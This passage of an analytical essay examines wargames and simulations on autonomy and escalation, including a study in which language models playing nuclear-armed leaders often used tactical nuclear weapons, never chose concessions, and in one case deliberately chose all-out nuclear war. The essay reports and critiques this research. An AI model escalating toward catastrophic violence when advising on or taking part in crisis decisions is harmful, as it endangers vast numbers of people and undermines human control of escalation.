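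China declared it would impose its will on the region. During a joint exercise, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, while China watched. China's AI system then recommended blockading a single Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a large missile attack, and the allied fleets withdrew.

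Players on the two sides understood the same moves differently. China may have seen attacking machines as a limited step because nobody died, but it led directly to the loss of the submarine. RAND's summary reports that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, and that the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. It also suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

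According to the Sasakawa account, RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines take the physical risks. Japan and the United States mostly followed this pattern, and it left them reacting to China's moves. That is a disadvantage of keeping people in control, but the evidence comes from one game with one set of players, and another group might have ignored the lone destroyer.

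In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) reduced this problem by running nearly identical games side by side. National security professionals responded to a crisis in which an enemy had shot down one of their aircraft. Some teams learned that it was a drone and others that it had a crew, so he could trace differences between the two groups to that fact. He also checked the results with a survey experiment. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report of a talk he gave, no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

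A government that loses a drone can thus let the matter drop more easily. The rival knows this, so sending a drone shows less commitment. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019), some players in his games chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because that put lives at stake. Many teams asked for both, using the crewed bomber to show resolve and the uncrewed one to show capability.

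Lin-Greenberg adds that drones may make leaders more willing to start a confrontation. The result could be more frequent but less severe crises. His games began after the shootdown, so they are better evidence of how crises develop than of how often they start.

An article on wargaming in War on the Rocks argues that much of a game's value lies in how players reach their decisions, which a questionnaire may never reveal. A single game can uncover a misunderstanding planners had not considered, but it can't show how often it would occur. Repeated games with random assignment come closer to showing that. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that used this method to vary what players knew about a rival's use of AI.

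### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can repeat a simulation far more often if AI models replace the human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced an intention and chose an action, and the action could differ from the stated intention. Neither model could see the other's choice before making its own.

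An accident rule occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. These accidents resemble a force going further than its owner ordered before it can be called back.

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7% in the table is a single case.

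| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini reached all-out war once, by deliberate choice. GPT-5.2's games suggest that an accident is more likely to be catastrophic when the player has already escalated close to all-out war to make a threat believable.

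The threats rarely worked. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time when the action involved using tactical weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible but still reached nuclear use by turn 4.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of the others. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause of the difference. Other parts of a game's design can matter too. A later test described in War on the Rocks put two simulated nuclear powers into a border crisis, and the players avoided war in the first two runs, where they set their own goals.

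A simulation like Payne's shows how particular models behave under particular rules, which is useful to anyone considering using such a model to advise a government. It is poor evidence of how human leaders would behave, because the models risked nothing and, as Payne notes, used nuclear weapons far more readily than one would expect from the historical record.

### More credible threats or more accidents

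Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine can make a nuclear threat more credible, because the machine won't hesitate over the consequences unless it is programmed to. They consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them. In 2019, however, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own automatic system, because newer weapons leave leaders too little time to respond.

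Critics reply that sensors fail, hackers may interfere, and people trust machines too easily. They also point out that developers have no data from real nuclear attacks for training or testing a warning system. An automated system in Petrov's place might have treated the false report as real.

Both sides could be right, because a threat can deter more often and still cause more wars. Suppose a rival would cross a red line 40% of the time if a human controlled the response, and the human would then launch 10% of the time. The chance of nuclear use is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. Suppose automation lowers the chance of crossing by 9 points, the same as the fall in support among the MPs, but launches 90% of the time when the rival crosses. The chance of nuclear use becomes 0.31 × 0.9 = 27.9%. To bring the risk back to 4%, automation would have to cut the chance of crossing to about 4.4%. False alarms would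 add to the risk even if the rival never crossed.

The numbers are invented, apart from the 9 points, but they show that advocates of automated launch would have to prove the threat deters almost every challenge, not just that people find it more credible. None of the surveys, wargames or simulations found an effect that large. The case for Perimeter as its officers described it is stronger, because it was meant to let leaders wait and left the final decision to a human.

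### Making posture visible

Governments have long used confidence-building measures, agreed steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required American and Soviet warships to keep clear of one another, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar international autonomous incidents agreement in a 2021 report for CNAS, a Washington research institute. They worried that combat between autonomous systems could become too fast for people to control escalation or end a war.

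Such an agreement might set distances that uncrewed vessels must keep from other ships, or require a light that shows when a vessel may fire without asking a person. A captain could easily check the distances by watching how other ships move, but the light would be harder to check because he can't see what mode a ship's software is in. The ship's owner could also change the mode in a second or show the wrong light on purpose. In RAND's game, full autonomy was meant as a signal of resolve, so some commanders might want to exaggerate how autonomous their vessels are.

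Rules about behaviour therefore look more promising than declarations about software, and they may help even without a rival's consent. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States should lead on safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China doesn't agree. If American drones always kept the same distance, a Chinese officer could more easily recognise that a drone coming closer was malfunctioning.

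Schwartz and Horowitz note that China, France, Britain and the United States have each made policy commitments to limit the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Their list does not include Russia, whose predecessor, the Soviet Union, developed Perimeter. Other countries also have no obvious way to check such a commitment without access to some of a government's most secret systems.

A harder problem could arise if one country gained a large lead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether rivals might attack the United States to prevent it from developing AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. They propose a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would show rivals that it wouldn't use such AI to destroy them. The American government would have to persuade rivals that it would keep this promise even when it could easily break it.

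The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, a penalty large enough to prevent a breach today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. An aggressive government could also behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. Second, intentions change. A new president may not share the aims of the one who made the promise, and power may change the aims of a leader who stays in office. Making the promise public offers limited protection, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

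Restraint is more feasible if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI could give any country such an advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 30% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. If the rival would go to war over a risk of 5%, measures that lowered the 30% to 20% would reduce the combined risk to 4% and prevent the war. But if the rival were already certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same measures would lower the risk only from 30% to 20%, which is still above 5%.

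Patell and Guest's options include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models, and changing the rules on personnel and war powers. A rival would have trouble confirming that a secret military model followed the published specification. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. Such a guarantee wouldn't depend on the intentions of future leaders, but some versions need technology that doesn't exist yet. The rival would also have to be sure that the United States had not kept a second, unrestricted system elsewhere.
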